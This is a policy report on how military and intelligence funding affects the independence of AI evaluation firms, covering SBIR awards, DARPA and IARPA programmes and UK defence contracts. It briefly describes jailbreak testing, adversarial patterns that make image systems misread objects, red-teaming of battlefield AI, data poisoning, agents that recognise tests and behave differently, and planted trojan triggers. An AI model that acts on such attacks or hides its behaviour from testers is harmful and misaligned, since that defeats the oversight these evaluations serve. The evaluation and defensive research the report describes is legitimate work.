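# Defence and intelligence funding of AI evaluation firms, and what it does to their independence

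## What AI evaluation firms do and who pays them

AI evaluation firms are companies and nonprofits that test artificial intelligence systems they did not build. They measure what a system can do, look for ways it can fail or be misused, and report the results to decision-makers, such as a developer about to release the system or an organisation considering buying it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) puts the dedicated workforce for evaluating the most capable models at only a few hundred people, including those at government institutes. Some evaluation firms get part of their income from armed forces and intelligence agencies. Supporters of this funding think it helps a young field grow, while critics think it biases the results. Both sides use the word "independent", which has at least three meanings.

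*AI evaluation* means testing an AI model or system to measure what it can do, how it fails and what risks it poses. *Red teaming* is a form of evaluation in which authorised people try to attack or misuse the system. *AI assurance* is the wider work of producing evidence that a system is safe, secure and reliable enough for a stated use. The use matters because a chatbot good enough to summarise minutes may not be good enough to advise on drug doses. Karner, Knack and colleagues (2026), in *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, drew on 15 interviews with officials and suppliers and found that people use "assurance" for anything from narrow technical tests to legal compliance and the ethics of the organisation using the system.

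### What the firms sell

The basic product is a test report. The firm and its client agree on a question and a version of the system. The client arranges access, usually just the ability to send inputs and read outputs. The firm then runs tasks or attacks, scores the outputs and writes up the failures. According to Brundage and colleagues, testers of the leading commercial models rarely get more than a few weeks, and often only days, under a confidential contract that also governs publication. Some testers now get more than that. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes commitments by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has.

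Firms also sell benchmarks, red-team exercises and monitoring software. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so a client can use it to compare rival systems or retest one after an update. In a red-team exercise, people probe a system for weaknesses over a limited period. OpenAI reported in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that, before launching GPT-4o, it gave more than 100 outside red teamers, who spoke 45 languages between them, access to successive versions of the model over several months. Monitoring software tracks a system after delivery, when its input data may come to differ from its training data and an update may change its behaviour.

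The British firm Advai sells most of this range. *Breaking AI to Make it Better* (2025), a UK government case study, lists benchmarking, automated stress tests and live monitoring among the firm's products. Consulting and training are another large part of the trade, and help clients write their own assurance procedures.

A 2024 test in US military medicine gives an idea of what a client gets. The Pentagon wanted to know how chatbots would behave in its health system. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which buys and promotes AI, sponsored the test, and an outside organisation, Humane Intelligence, conducted it, according to a Pentagon release that OrangeSlices AI reposted as *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*. More than 200 clinicians and health analysts tested three popular language models on summarising clinical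 notes and giving medical advice, using fictional patients. They produced over 800 findings of possible bias or vulnerability.

DefenseScoop's *CDAO exposes 'biases that could impact the military's healthcare system'* reports that officials said some of the biases concerned demographics but gave little further detail. They also withheld the names of the three models, saying that masking them prevented bias in the evaluation. Outsiders can learn little from the 800 findings without knowing how many conversations produced them, how serious each one was and which product it involved. The results were more useful to the Pentagon, which planned to turn them into benchmark datasets for judging future vendors.

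### How the results enter a decision

Before a release, a developer can use outside test results to fix a model or to support its case for launching it. Brundage and colleagues cite tests by the British and American government institutes that found safety problems, which the developers then fixed. Most such testing is voluntary, though lawmakers are starting to require it. Illinois, for instance, will require large developers to undergo annual outside audits from 2028.

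Buyers use evaluation results to choose between suppliers, or to rule most of them out early. Advai is building the UK Ministry of Defence a platform for doing this. The ministry's *Launching the AI Model Arena* (2025) describes a system that can assess up to 100 models at once for performance, reliability, robustness and security, before those that pass go on to fuller testing. Karner and colleagues point out that this kind of contest works poorly for AI built into a larger military platform, where failures may come from how the AI connects to the rest of the platform.

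After buying a system, an organisation still has to decide where to use it and under what restrictions. Some officials in that study valued assurance because it helps senior people understand a system's limits before deployment and addresses their worries about who will answer for a failure. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that a finding should hold only for the version, purpose and setting that the evaluator examined. In their example, one model drafts emails and screens job applicants, and only the screening may call for independent verification.

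No test can prove that an AI system is safe. The system may be capable of worse behaviour than testers find, so a clean report may mean that the system is safe or that the testers didn't search enough. Someone has to decide what to look for, how hard to look, and how serious a failure must be to count. Whoever pays for the evaluation can influence each of these decisions without altering any scores.

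### The four kinds of payer

Critics worry most about payment from developers. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company invites outside testers to validate its safety claims, guard against blind spots, and foster trust in its safeguards. These aims conflict when a test goes badly, because the result that reveals a blind spot also damages trust. The developer picks the tester and largely controls what becomes public. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), one company declined to name organisations it used for evaluation.

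Kalkar and colleagues compare this arrangement to banks shopping around for credit ratings before the 2008 crisis. Kalkar and a co-author, Chowdhury, are both affiliated with Humane Intelligence PBC, so they have a stake in how this market develops. Several of Brundage's co-authors also work for testing organisations.

An organisation buying an AI system wants to know whether it will work in its own hands, but often lacks the staff to find out. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* makes this point about military buyers, who need specialist judgement to tell whether an AI system works as intended. Buyers also distrust what vendors tell them, and several of the officials whom Karner and colleagues interviewed saw vendors' safety claims as companies marking their own homework. Buyers therefore have good reason to pay for an honest test. But they may also badly want the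 system, and they usually have a timetable. One interviewee described a view within British defence of assurance as "standing still and thinking about the problem".

Philanthropic donors, who have no product to sell or install, pay for public knowledge about risks they think important. Their priorities therefore help determine which testers exist. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of advanced AI systems, relies mainly on donations from foundations and individuals. Epoch AI, a research nonprofit that also builds benchmarks, reports on its *Funders* page a grant of about $22.7 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in October 2026. That grant was for general support, but others from the same donor were for particular projects, so donors too can steer the work.

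Government's motives are the hardest of any payer's to judge, because it pays for evaluation for several reasons. When it buys an AI system, it wants what other buyers want. It may also want warning of dangers to the public. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, is among METR's donors, and the European AI Office pays METR for technical help with assessing loss-of-control risks. Government may also want to develop an AI assurance industry. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) presents assurance as a way to build confidence in AI and so speed its adoption. A defence ministry can fund a testing firm's research, hope the firm becomes a national asset, and then hire it to test systems the armed forces are about to buy.

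### Three meanings of independence

A tester is independent *of the developer* if the company that made the system has no leverage over the tester through ownership, fees or access. It is independent *of the payer* if whoever funds the test cannot influence the findings, whether by narrowing the scope, blocking publication or withholding the next contract. It is independent *of the user* if the people who will operate the system have no such leverage.

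These are easy to confuse, since in the most familiar case the developer is also the payer, and a tester that refuses AI companies' money seems to have dealt with the whole problem. Legislators have tended to write the rule that way. As Kalkar and colleagues summarise them, the Illinois law asks for auditors who are financially independent of the frontier companies, and a bill in Ohio asks for independence from the AI industry. A firm that lived entirely on Pentagon contracts could satisfy either condition. (AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions of its own for calling an evaluation independent.)

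METR shows that an evaluator can be independent of AI companies' money and still depend on their cooperation. It takes no money from AI companies and, according to its *Why donate?*, relies on a wide range of donors to keep its evaluations independent, so no single donor should have much influence over it. But it needs developers' cooperation to see their models, and it uses large amounts of free tokens, which are in effect credit for running those models. Elizabeth Barnes of METR, in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, called the organisation "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives" and gave free model access as an example. She also mentioned being open to donations from individual lab employees, though METR's current rules exclude donations from employees of frontier companies. Banning donations is easier than removing the need for access, because a tester that offends a developer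 may not get to see its next model.

Advai is in nearly the opposite position. Its motto is "We don't make AI - we break it", and the ministry calls the Model Arena vendor-neutral. If that is right, and no supplier in the Arena has any power over Advai, the firm is fully independent of the companies whose models it tests.

Advai works much more closely with the military user. Defence bodies have funded it since 2020, beginning with the Defence and Security Accelerator (DASA), which backs new technology for the armed forces. In the Arena, the ministry supplies the use cases and requirements, and has said it wants the tool to speed up adoption. Advai (2025) says the company works closely with customers and tailors the test framework to their needs. A notice on Find a Tender, the UK government's procurement site, lists Advai as one of five suppliers sharing £17.5 million of work for the ministry's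 Defence AI Centre, some of it on assurance.

None of this shows that Advai has softened a result, and tailoring a test to its use is good practice. The ministry also has a strong reason to want bad news early, since its own people would be relying on a model that failed in the field. But if the Arena found that none of 100 models was fit for a job the armed forces urgently wanted done, the result would disappoint Advai's customer, and neutrality between vendors would not protect the firm from that kind of pressure.

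### Dual-use work and defence money

Much of what these firms make is *dual-use*, meaning that it has both civilian and military uses, or can serve both defence and attack. Advai and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) have developed printable patterns that cause an image-recognition system to mislabel an object or miss it altogether. The system's owner can use the patterns to stress-test it, and an army can use them to hide a vehicle from someone else's drone. A defence agency that funds such research may be paying for better tests, a way to defeat an adversary's AI, or both.

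Defence and intelligence money means payment from an armed force, a defence ministry or an intelligence agency, or from a body that funds research or invests mainly on their behalf. In the United States that takes in:

- the Pentagon and DARPA, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds high-risk military research;
- IARPA, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which does similar work for the intelligence agencies;
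- In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit investor that draws its money mainly from the CIA and other US agencies.

In Britain, defence and intelligence funding covers money from the Ministry of Defence (including DASA and Dstl), the intelligence agencies, and the National Security Strategic Investment Fund, a partner in the Model Arena. Research awards, testing contracts, subcontracts and equity stakes all count.

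Grants from civilian bodies such as the AI Security Institute do not count as defence or intelligence funding, even when the subject is cyberattack or biological weapons. Fees that an AI developer pays its testers do not count either, even if the developer sells to the military. Some cases involve both civilian and defence bodies. Before the Model Arena, Advai tested models from several suppliers for the Royal Navy in partnership with a unit of the Home Office, a civilian department. That counts as defence work because the Navy was the prospective user.

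## Small-business research awards

Advai entered British defence work through a scheme for new technology. The closest American equivalent is Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR), which reserves part of federal research budgets for small firms. Most firms that win an SBIR award from the Pentagon have had no previous dealings with the department, according to the National Academies' *Review of the SBIR and STTR Programs at the Department of Defense* (2026). The first payments are modest, but they give firms a right to receive later contracts without competition, which can be worth far more.

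### Where the money comes from

Federal agencies fund SBIR from their research budgets, not from a separate appropriation by Congress. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026), any agency with an outside research budget of $100 million or more must set aside 3.2 per cent of it for the programme. Agencies with $1 billion or more must set aside another 0.45 per cent for Small Business Technology Transfer (STTR), a sister programme for firms working with a university or other research institution. The Pentagon has the largest SBIR and STTR programmes. In fiscal 2023 it allotted them nearly $2.9 billion, which the National Academies put at about 2 per cent of the Pentagon's budget for research, development and testing.

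CSIS's *SBIR and STTR Reauthorization and the Future of Small Business Innovation* (2026) states that a recipient must be a for-profit, American-owned business with no more than 500 employees. This prevents some important evaluators, including nonprofits such as METR, from winning awards themselves, though a nonprofit research institution can be a firm's partner under STTR. Intelligence agencies are exempt from running the programme, and only the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which works with maps and satellite imagery, takes part voluntarily. Civilian agencies also run SBIR programmes, but almost all the defence and intelligence funding comes from the military.

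### Topics, prototypes and data rights

An award usually begins with a topic, a description of a problem the agency wants solved. A technical official drafts it, drawing on suggestions from military and civilian staff. The Air Force and the Missile Defense Agency also ask large defence contractors for ideas. Firms then send proposals, which reviewers judge on technical merit, the team's qualifications and commercial potential. In the Navy, the topic's author is one of the reviewers. The National Academies found that at the Defense Threat Reduction Agency the author is generally the only reviewer. A single official there can in effect choose both the problem and the firm that will work on it.

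In 2018 the Air Force began experimenting with open topics, which let firms propose their own ideas within a broad field. Research by Howell and colleagues, cited by the National Academies, found that this drew new firms into defence work. Since 2022, Congress has required every participating agency to run at least one open-topic competition a year, although smaller agencies struggle to find people who can judge the proposals. Firms' freedom is still limited, because the Air Force ranks open-topic proposals first by defence need.

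Phase I pays for a feasibility study. The U.S. Army's *Army SBIR|STTR unveils $250K AI/ML decision-support funding opportunity* (2025) lists a ceiling of $250,000 over six months, while Dynepic's *Phase I SBIR Contract Awarded* (2024) reports a $75,000 contract from the Air Force. Phase II pays for a prototype, and awards are often $1 million to $2 million. The federal record for *NEMESIS*, an Army sensing project, shows a 2025 award of $1,996,365. Some calls let a firm with enough earlier work skip the feasibility study and go "Direct to Phase II".

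The U.S. Army received 420 proposals for its first open topic on AI and gave 39 firms a Phase I contract. Of those firms, 26 shared nearly $50 million in Phase II, according to the U.S. Army's *Army invests nearly $50 million in artificial intelligence and machine learning*. About one proposal in sixteen therefore led to a prototype contract.

The firm keeps unusually strong rights in what it makes. The programme protects the firm's technical data as proprietary for 20 years. This worries some defence officials because they may later want another company to maintain the product or compete with it. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency therefore uses an SBIR contract when it wants a company to keep a product available, and a traditional contract when it wants to control the technology itself.

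These rights let an evaluation firm sell banks or hospitals a testing tool that the Pentagon paid to develop. ObjectSecurity, a San Diego company with more than 20 years of federal work, says it is now taking its AI assurance tools to private customers. Owning a tool does not determine whether a firm may publish what it finds with it.

### Why Phase III is the prize

Phase III covers any contract that continues earlier SBIR work but is paid for with non-SBIR money, usually from the buyer's ordinary budget. Because the firm has already competed in the earlier phases, an agency can give it the contract without asking anyone else to bid.

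The other terms of Phase III awards are just as generous. The National Academies list no limit on their value, number or length, and no deadline for making them. Any federal agency can make one, even if a different agency paid for the research, and a subcontract from a large defence company can count as one. A firm keeps the right even if it outgrows the programme's size limit or another company buys it. The U.S. Army's *Army Awards Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) Phase 3 $248.5M IDIQ* (2026) describes a ten-year contract for a maker of aircraft transponders, with a ceiling roughly 1,000 times the Army's limit for a feasibility study.

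Evaluation firms may find this right easier to use than most, because a Phase III contract must derive from, extend or complete the earlier work, and a tool that stress-tests one language model can often test the next. On a page headed *Procure ObjectSecurity Through SBIR Phase III*, ObjectSecurity offers federal buyers testing, software licences and support, among other things.

No agency has to buy the firm's work, however. The firm needs an official who has money and wants the work, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with that official. Under the rules, agencies must prefer the original developer where practicable. This gives the firm some protection by making it harder for an agency to replace a strict tester with a more lenient one, but the agency can still decide to do less testing.

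### Awards for testing AI

Two recent awards came from an Army competition, xTechScalable AI 2, in which firms had to win a prize before they could submit an SBIR proposal. The copy of the call on Sweetspot, a contract-search site, caps Direct to Phase II awards at $2 million over 18 months (*xTechScalable AI 2*). The call asked for automated tools to measure AI risks and propose ways to reduce them and, as a separate topic, for automated testing of the pipelines the Army uses to develop and run its models.

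Dynamo AI (2025) won a Direct to Phase II contract on the risk topic. It will build tests for leaks of private data, false statements, and "jailbreaking", in which a user gets around a model's safeguards. It will also supply guardrails, software that restricts what a model can take in or put out, so the Army is buying the tests and part of the remedy from the same company.

Striveworks won a Phase II award on the pipeline topic, according to Intelligence Community News' *U.S. Army awards Striveworks SBIR Phase II* (2026). Neither firm disclosed the amount of its award, but the ceiling in the call suggests that each received at most about $2 million.

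Striveworks has a much larger commercial interest in military AI. It sells Chariot, a platform for building and running models, and its evaluation service can run inside Chariot. In January 2026, the month the testing award was announced, the Army agreed terms for buying up to $70 million of Chariot licences over two years. HigherGov's contract entry, *W56KGU26DA001*, lists one bid and no orders yet. It classes the deal as full and open competition and does not mention SBIR, so there is no reason to count the deal as a Phase III award. According to a company statement in OrangeSlices AI's *DoW awards $70M IDIQ to AIOps leader Striveworks* (2026), up to 950,000 defence personnel could get access.

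The Air Force is paying Arize AI to evaluate NIPRGPT, an experimental chatbot that its staff use on the military's unclassified network. Arize is to measure the quality, safety, efficiency and compliance of the chatbot's output. Intelligence Community News' *Arize AI earns AFWERX direct-to-Phase II SBIR contract* gives the company's own figure for the contract, about $1.2 million over 12 months.

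ObjectSecurity's award is easier to check. The company announced a Phase II contract of about $1 million from the Air Force for tools to assess whether AI systems are trustworthy. inknowvation's *Company Profile*, which republishes award data, lists it at $999,980 in 2022. The announcement quotes the Air Force's call, in which the Air Force stressed keeping systems confidential, intact and available, the classic concerns of computer security. The firm also received a larger Navy award, $1,239,968 for work on 5G networks, so AI testing is only one of its lines of defence research.

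According to inknowvation's *Secure AI*, CalypsoAI, another testing firm, began a $49,983 feasibility study for the Air Force in December 2019, as part of a project that eventually brought the company $3,299,983. The Navy also gave the company $149,855 to study ways of testing and certifying models before deployment, according to inknowvation's *(9) Trusted (Certified) AI*.

### An invented example

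Plumbline, an invented firm, tests chatbots for banks and hospitals. It earns $1.5 million a year from them, and this income grows by $100,000 annually. Plumbline then wins a Phase I award of $250,000, followed by a Phase II award of $2 million spread evenly over 18 months. In the fourth year, it gets either a Phase III contract worth $4 million a year or nothing. The figures are also invented, although the first two awards match the Army's ceilings.

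| Year | Stage | Defence income | Other income | Defence share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Phase I | $0.25m | $1.5m | 14% |
| 2 | Phase II, first 12 months | $1.33m | $1.6m | 45% |
| 3 | Phase II, last 6 months | $0.67m | $1.7m | 28% |
| 4, with Phase III | Phase III | $4m | $1.8m | 69% |
| 4, without Phase III | None | $0 | $1.8m | 0% |

Plumbline looks less dependent on the military in year 3 than in year 2, but it is probably under more pressure. Its revenue has fallen by about a fifth, it may have hired people for the prototype, and an official is deciding whether to give it a contract that would more than double its size. If it writes a harsh report on a system that official wants, it could lose the contract. Anyone judging the firm's independence would need to know which contracts it hopes to win as well as its current income.

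A rule limiting defence income to half of revenue would not have restricted Plumbline until year 4, when it had already spent three years working towards a Phase III contract. If its private business had grown faster, Plumbline would have depended less on the same awards.

### What the National Academies found

Plumbline's large Phase III contract is unusual. The National Academies identified 5,919 firms that won Pentagon SBIR or STTR awards between 2012 and 2020 and traced their other federal funding. The Pentagon spent $13.5 billion on the awards and $59.2 billion on other contracts with the same firms, or more than $4 for each award dollar. But of the firms that received these other contracts, 85 per cent got them for research and only 15 per cent for procurement, meaning the purchase of finished goods and services.

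Feldman states in *Overview of the SBIR Program* (2025) that only firms with more than 50 awards won any Pentagon procurement contracts. That is hard to reconcile with the 15 per cent figure unless she means a gain over comparable firms. The National Academies warn that public records miss many sales, because a small firm's technology often reaches the military through a subcontract or after a larger company buys the firm. The Academies also had no access to classified contracts.

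Firms with five or more Phase I awards were about 20 percentage points more likely than similar federal research contractors to win defence contracts outside the programme, while firms with one or two gained only slightly more Pentagon work than those contractors. The National Academies think repeated awards give firms technical credibility, contacts and practice with military contracting.

Other explanations are possible. Officials may keep choosing firms that were already good, and weaker ones may drop out before their fifth award. Some of the more than 34,000 firms in the comparison group, which did federal research without a Pentagon SBIR or STTR award, may never have wanted military customers. The statistical model adjusts for lasting differences between firms, but a company that decides one year to pursue defence work will both apply for SBIR awards and bid for other contracts, so its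 later success would look like an effect of the award. Comparing firms that narrowly won with firms that narrowly lost would be a better test.

The National Academies describe the findings as correlation and caution against reading the $4 as a return on investment, since it is further government spending. The total also does not show that the later contracts used technology from the earlier awards. The review recommends making the programmes permanent, and the Army Research Office paid for it, according to its front matter. Congress had required a review, and the sponsorship does not discredit the data, but critics question the same arrangement in AI testing.

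Firms that win many awards tend to receive more Pentagon money from elsewhere. For the independence of evaluation firms, this pattern matters more than whether the awards led to the extra money or the firms would have received it anyway. The study covers all kinds of technology, though, and gives no separate result for AI testers. They might find procurement easier, since producing software for testing models doesn't require a factory.

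### The lapse and the 2026 law

Firms in the programme also depend on Congress to renew it. The programme's authority expired on 30 September 2025, after Senator Joni Ernst insisted on immediate reforms and Senator Edward Markey sought a one-year extension before any reforms. For more than six months, agencies could not issue new calls or commit new SBIR funds. CSIS warned of layoffs and suspended research. Dynamo AI and Striveworks announced their awards during the lapse but did not say when the Army had signed them. Phase III contracts could continue because they do not use SBIR funds, and the Army awarded the transponder contract on 2 April 2026.

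The U.S. *Small Business Innovation and Economic Security Act*, which the president signed on 13 April 2026, renewed both programmes until 30 September 2031. From fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, each agency must limit how many proposals a firm can submit per year, per call or per topic. It can waive the limit for urgent topics, but for no more than 5 per cent of them.

The caps target "SBIR mills", critics' term for firms that depend on repeated research awards. War on the Rocks (2025) found that 25 companies had received 15 per cent of the $27.5 billion that the Pentagon awarded in Phases I and II over 20 years. CSIS cites government auditors who found that firms with 50 or more Phase II awards made up less than 1 per cent of recipients in the 2010s. The National Academies opposed restrictions on experienced firms, arguing that they often do the most useful work. A cap could reduce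 the competition a small AI tester faces from such firms, but it would also limit the tester's own attempts to reach a fifth award.

The law also tightens the screening for foreign ties that Congress introduced in 2022. Agencies must look at a firm's foreign owners, investors and debts, its staff's affiliations, its technology licences, and its leaders' business relationships in countries of concern. They must reject a firm if they find a security risk connecting it to anyone on any of eight government lists, including the list of Chinese military companies. They must also reject a firm if the main evidence of a risk is classified, and they may decide how much to tell the firm. A rejected firm can reapply in a later round.

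This screening can protect a tester's independence by exposing a hidden investor or creditor. It can also narrow the tester's choice of customers. A firm could expect questions if it licensed its tools to a Chinese AI developer, and might turn down such a deal to keep its chances of an American award.

Other provisions are meant to get more firms into Phase III. Agencies must train contracting staff to use these awards, and the federal procurement database must label them and link them to the earlier research. The Pentagon has no systematic way to track Phase III money, so outsiders cannot reliably work out how much of it an evaluation firm receives.

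The largest new payments are "strategic breakthrough" awards of up to $30 million over no more than four years, for firms that have already won a Phase II award. An agency can spend up to 0.5 per cent of its outside research budget on them, which is nearly a sixth of its SBIR money. The firm must match the award dollar for dollar with new private investment or new government money from outside Phases I and II. At the Pentagon, at least a fifth of the match must come from the department, and a senior acquisition official must commit to including the product in its budget plans. A testing firm that took the full $30 million and raised the minimum match would get at least $36 million of its $60 million total from the Pentagon.

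## Research programmes, contracts and equity

Small-business awards go only to small, for-profit American companies. The research programmes of DARPA and IARPA are also open to universities, nonprofits and large defence manufacturers, and fund work that may take years to lead to a product, or never do so. The Pentagon also buys testing directly, and In-Q-Tel buys shares in young technology firms. A testing firm could receive all four kinds of funding at once, and each would give the funder a different kind of influence over it.

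### How a DARPA programme works

A DARPA programme starts when a programme manager thinks an important problem has become solvable. Programme managers are usually scientists, engineers or military officers on a posting of a few years. The manager describes the problem in a public call, states how DARPA will measure progress and divides the work into parts. Teams then bid for these parts. DARPA often hires several teams to try rival solutions and another to test their work.

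DARPA's call for proposals, *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024), describes current ways of assessing AI as ad hoc and short on theory. It cites research finding that some abilities seemed to appear suddenly as models grew only because of how researchers had scored the tests. Ordinary tests show a buyer how a model did on the questions asked, but DARPA wants mathematics that can predict, with a guarantee, how the model will do on other questions.

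At the simplest level, a theory should predict a model's performance on specific problems. A harder task is to predict performance across a class of problems, such as logical reasoning. The most ambitious aim is to work out which model designs suit which class, ideally before training. The programme has two 18-month phases, and DARPA told bidders to budget for a January 2025 start.

Theory teams derive the predictions, and testing teams check them at scale on openly available models such as Meta's Llama. An organisation could bid for both jobs, but DARPA said it would not hire anyone for both, even as a subcontractor. DARPA also published a pass mark before hiring anyone, so a team can't easily redefine success later. For specific problems, a prediction must come within 5 per cent of the measured value. A theory that predicts a model will solve 80 of 100 unseen problems would pass if the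 model solved 78 and fail if it solved 70.

Kitware, an employee-owned American software company, is one of the testers. Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) puts the company's contract at $3.7 million. Kitware is building a toolkit, MAGNET, to test the theorists' predictions against large datasets and full-scale models. It also plans to issue "evaluation cards" that record the claims made in each evaluation and their conditions. If the theorist and the tester agree on a card before the test, neither can quietly change the question afterwards.

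This arrangement makes Kitware largely independent of the teams whose work it tests, though the two sides must cooperate closely and the theorists must fit their software to interfaces the testers define. Kitware does depend on DARPA, which pays everyone involved. But DARPA has less reason than most funders to want favourable results, because it has no product to launch and presents the programme as a test of a hypothesis that could prove false.

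DARPA ranks proposals first by technical merit, then by their contribution to its mission, and then by whether the costs are realistic. To do well on the mission criterion, a bidder has to show that it can get the technology to researchers, industry or the armed forces in a way that strengthens American defence. A firm that mostly tests hospital software could do this, but would have to explain how the military would benefit.

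DARPA also encourages bidders to release their work under open-source licences, which lets outsiders check the methods. A small-business award, by contrast, leaves the firm with data rights and a claim on follow-on contracts. A firm that finishes AI Quantified may have a better reputation and more skilled staff, but no exclusive product or comparable claim on the next contract. To stay in this line of work, it has to appeal to the next programme manager.

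### Red-teaming battlefield systems

Kitware has won a contract in another DARPA programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER). Researchers have often fooled AI systems, but mostly in laboratories where they control the data and can see inside the model. According to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), nobody knows how well such attacks would work in real operations. SABER aims to find out over 24 months by building a model red team and having it attack autonomous ground vehicles and drones.

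Nathaniel Bastian, an Army lieutenant colonel, manages the programme. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) divides the work between three groups. Companies select and supply tools for the red team. "Blue teams" provide AI systems they have already built. A government team, with help from national laboratories, develops further tools, uses them in the exercises and measures the effects. The two exercises, one for ground vehicles and one for drones, each last nine months and include four experiments.

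Bastian's scoring formula rewards the red team for doing more damage, more quickly and at lower cost:

R = 1 / (aP + bT + cC)

P is the fraction of normal performance that the system keeps under attack. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, scaled so they can be added. The weights a, b and c sum to one, and a higher R means a more effective red team. DARPA's target for the third experiment is a score 20 per cent above the baseline.

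In an invented example, a vehicle that normally averages 20 km/h slows to 10 km/h under attack, so P is 0.5. If T and C both start at 1 and the three weights are equal, R is 1.2. The red team then learns to prepare the same attack in half the time, which raises R to 1.5. This 25 per cent improvement meets the target, although the vehicle is no more vulnerable than before. R measures how good the red team is, so an officer deciding whether to send the vehicle into the field would also want to see P.

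SABER's approach is attractive for a tester's independence because it pays companies to cause failures. A firm whose client hopes for good news, by contrast, may hesitate to report a failure.

BAE Systems won a $3.9 million SABER contract in February 2026 (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*, 2026). In May, Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract, with Scientific Systems Company, a specialist in autonomous systems, on its team. Both contracts are about twice the $2 million ceiling in the Army's small-business competition for AI testing. Unlike Kitware, BAE is a major arms manufacturer, so it may learn about weaknesses in systems that compete with its own.

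Kitware's two contracts total $7.7 million, and the company has also worked on other DARPA and IARPA programmes. DARPA can separate testers from theorists within a programme, but a tester may still depend on DARPA from one programme to the next.

That dependence could grow if SABER succeeds. Bastian found that the Pentagon had no proper guidelines for accrediting AI red teams and no testing ground for them. He wants red teaming to spread across the whole department, and the companies in SABER would then be well placed to sell it. They might not be able to advertise their results, because part of the programme is classified.

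### AI Forge sets an agenda

AI Forge, DARPA's most ambitious attempt to influence AI safety research, gives testing firms very little money. DARPA launched it in June 2026 with the National Science Foundation, which funds civilian science, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing institute. According to DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), university-led teams will work on 15 challenges in three areas: interpretability (making an AI system's behaviour understandable to people), control (making it reliably carry out human intentions) and adversarial robustness (keeping it working under deliberate attack).

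Several of the challenges are about evaluation. One is to build tests that predict how an AI agent will perform in the field, even if the agent can recognise a test and behave differently. Another is to produce benchmarks that officials can trust when they certify a system. A third is to judge scientific work produced by AI systems that know more than the human experts checking it.

DARPA's guide for applicants, *AI Forge*, argues that problems like these are underfunded because solving them brings no quick commercial return. The argument is convincing for some of the military problems, such as stopping an agent from carrying information between classification levels. It is less convincing for interpretability, which leading AI developers already study, although DARPA says it wants to complement their work and focus on needs specific to national security.

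The money reaches universities through Riverside Research, a nonprofit. GovSignals operates the programme's online platform, and its *About AI Forge* describes the process. Each university can submit one short proposal per cycle. A governing council chooses which teams will pitch and then picks the winners. Winners sign a subcontract with Riverside and have 12 months to produce results. The lead researcher must be a US citizen or permanent resident. Companies can join a university's team if Riverside approves, but they can't lead one.

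DARPA told universities to expect projects of about $750,000 to $3 million, or possibly more. The cap in the first cycle was $1.5 million, excluding cloud computing costs. By August 2026 the platform listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects.

An evaluation firm might therefore earn a small share of one project, but it has more at stake in the choice of challenges. DARPA drew them up after a workshop in January 2026 with eight leading AI companies, chief AI officers from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies, and other government representatives. DARPA mentions no independent evaluators among the participants. On the programme's web page, *AI Forge*, it offers AI companies a chance to "help shape the verification infrastructure for the next generation of AI systems".

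Developers are helping to decide which questions about their own products receive public research money, though leaving them out would have been odd, since they know a lot about how their models fail. If officials later adopt a benchmark from AI Forge for certification, evaluation firms will have to offer it whether or not they think it measures the right thing. The guide is explicitly meant to steer the wider AI community towards capabilities that national security needs. DARPA plans to update the list of challenges every six months, which gives outsiders regular chances to argue for changes.

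AI Forge expects permissive open-source licences, and Riverside will fund only fundamental research. A small testing firm without DARPA funding could use the resulting tools for free.

### AICRAFT tries ideas quickly

DARPA has also paid AE Studio, a technology company, to look for research ideas that might otherwise go untested, through a small pilot programme called AICRAFT (Artificial Intelligence Control Research Amplification & Framework for Talent). AE Studio thinks that alignment researchers, who try to get AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend, have more ideas than they have engineers to test them.

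In early 2026 AE Studio invited researchers to propose high-risk ideas, planning to choose six and give each a two-week trial. Each researcher contributes about four hours in total, for a $1,000 stipend, and its engineers do the rest. AE Studio can recommend the most promising trials to DARPA for another three months of work. DARPA is paying for this as basic research, although some people in the field object to any military role in alignment.

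AICRAFT is much less formal than AI Quantified. AE Studio chooses the proposals, supplies the engineers, documents the results and recommends which work should continue. It has also told researchers that a successful pilot could lead to much larger government investment in alignment, so it has an interest in finding that the pilot succeeded. That may not matter much in a cheap two-week trial meant to show whether an idea deserves a proper test. It would matter more if DARPA expanded the scheme without adding a separate tester.

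### IARPA's search for hidden faults

IARPA's TrojAI, now complete, is one of the most thoroughly documented programmes in AI testing. It dealt with "trojans", hidden faults deliberately planted in a model, which behaves normally until it meets a particular trigger. In an example from IARPA's *TrojAI*, a system that distinguishes soldiers from civilians might classify anyone wearing a certain military patch as a civilian. Ordinary testing is unlikely to find such a fault because the trigger is rare by design.

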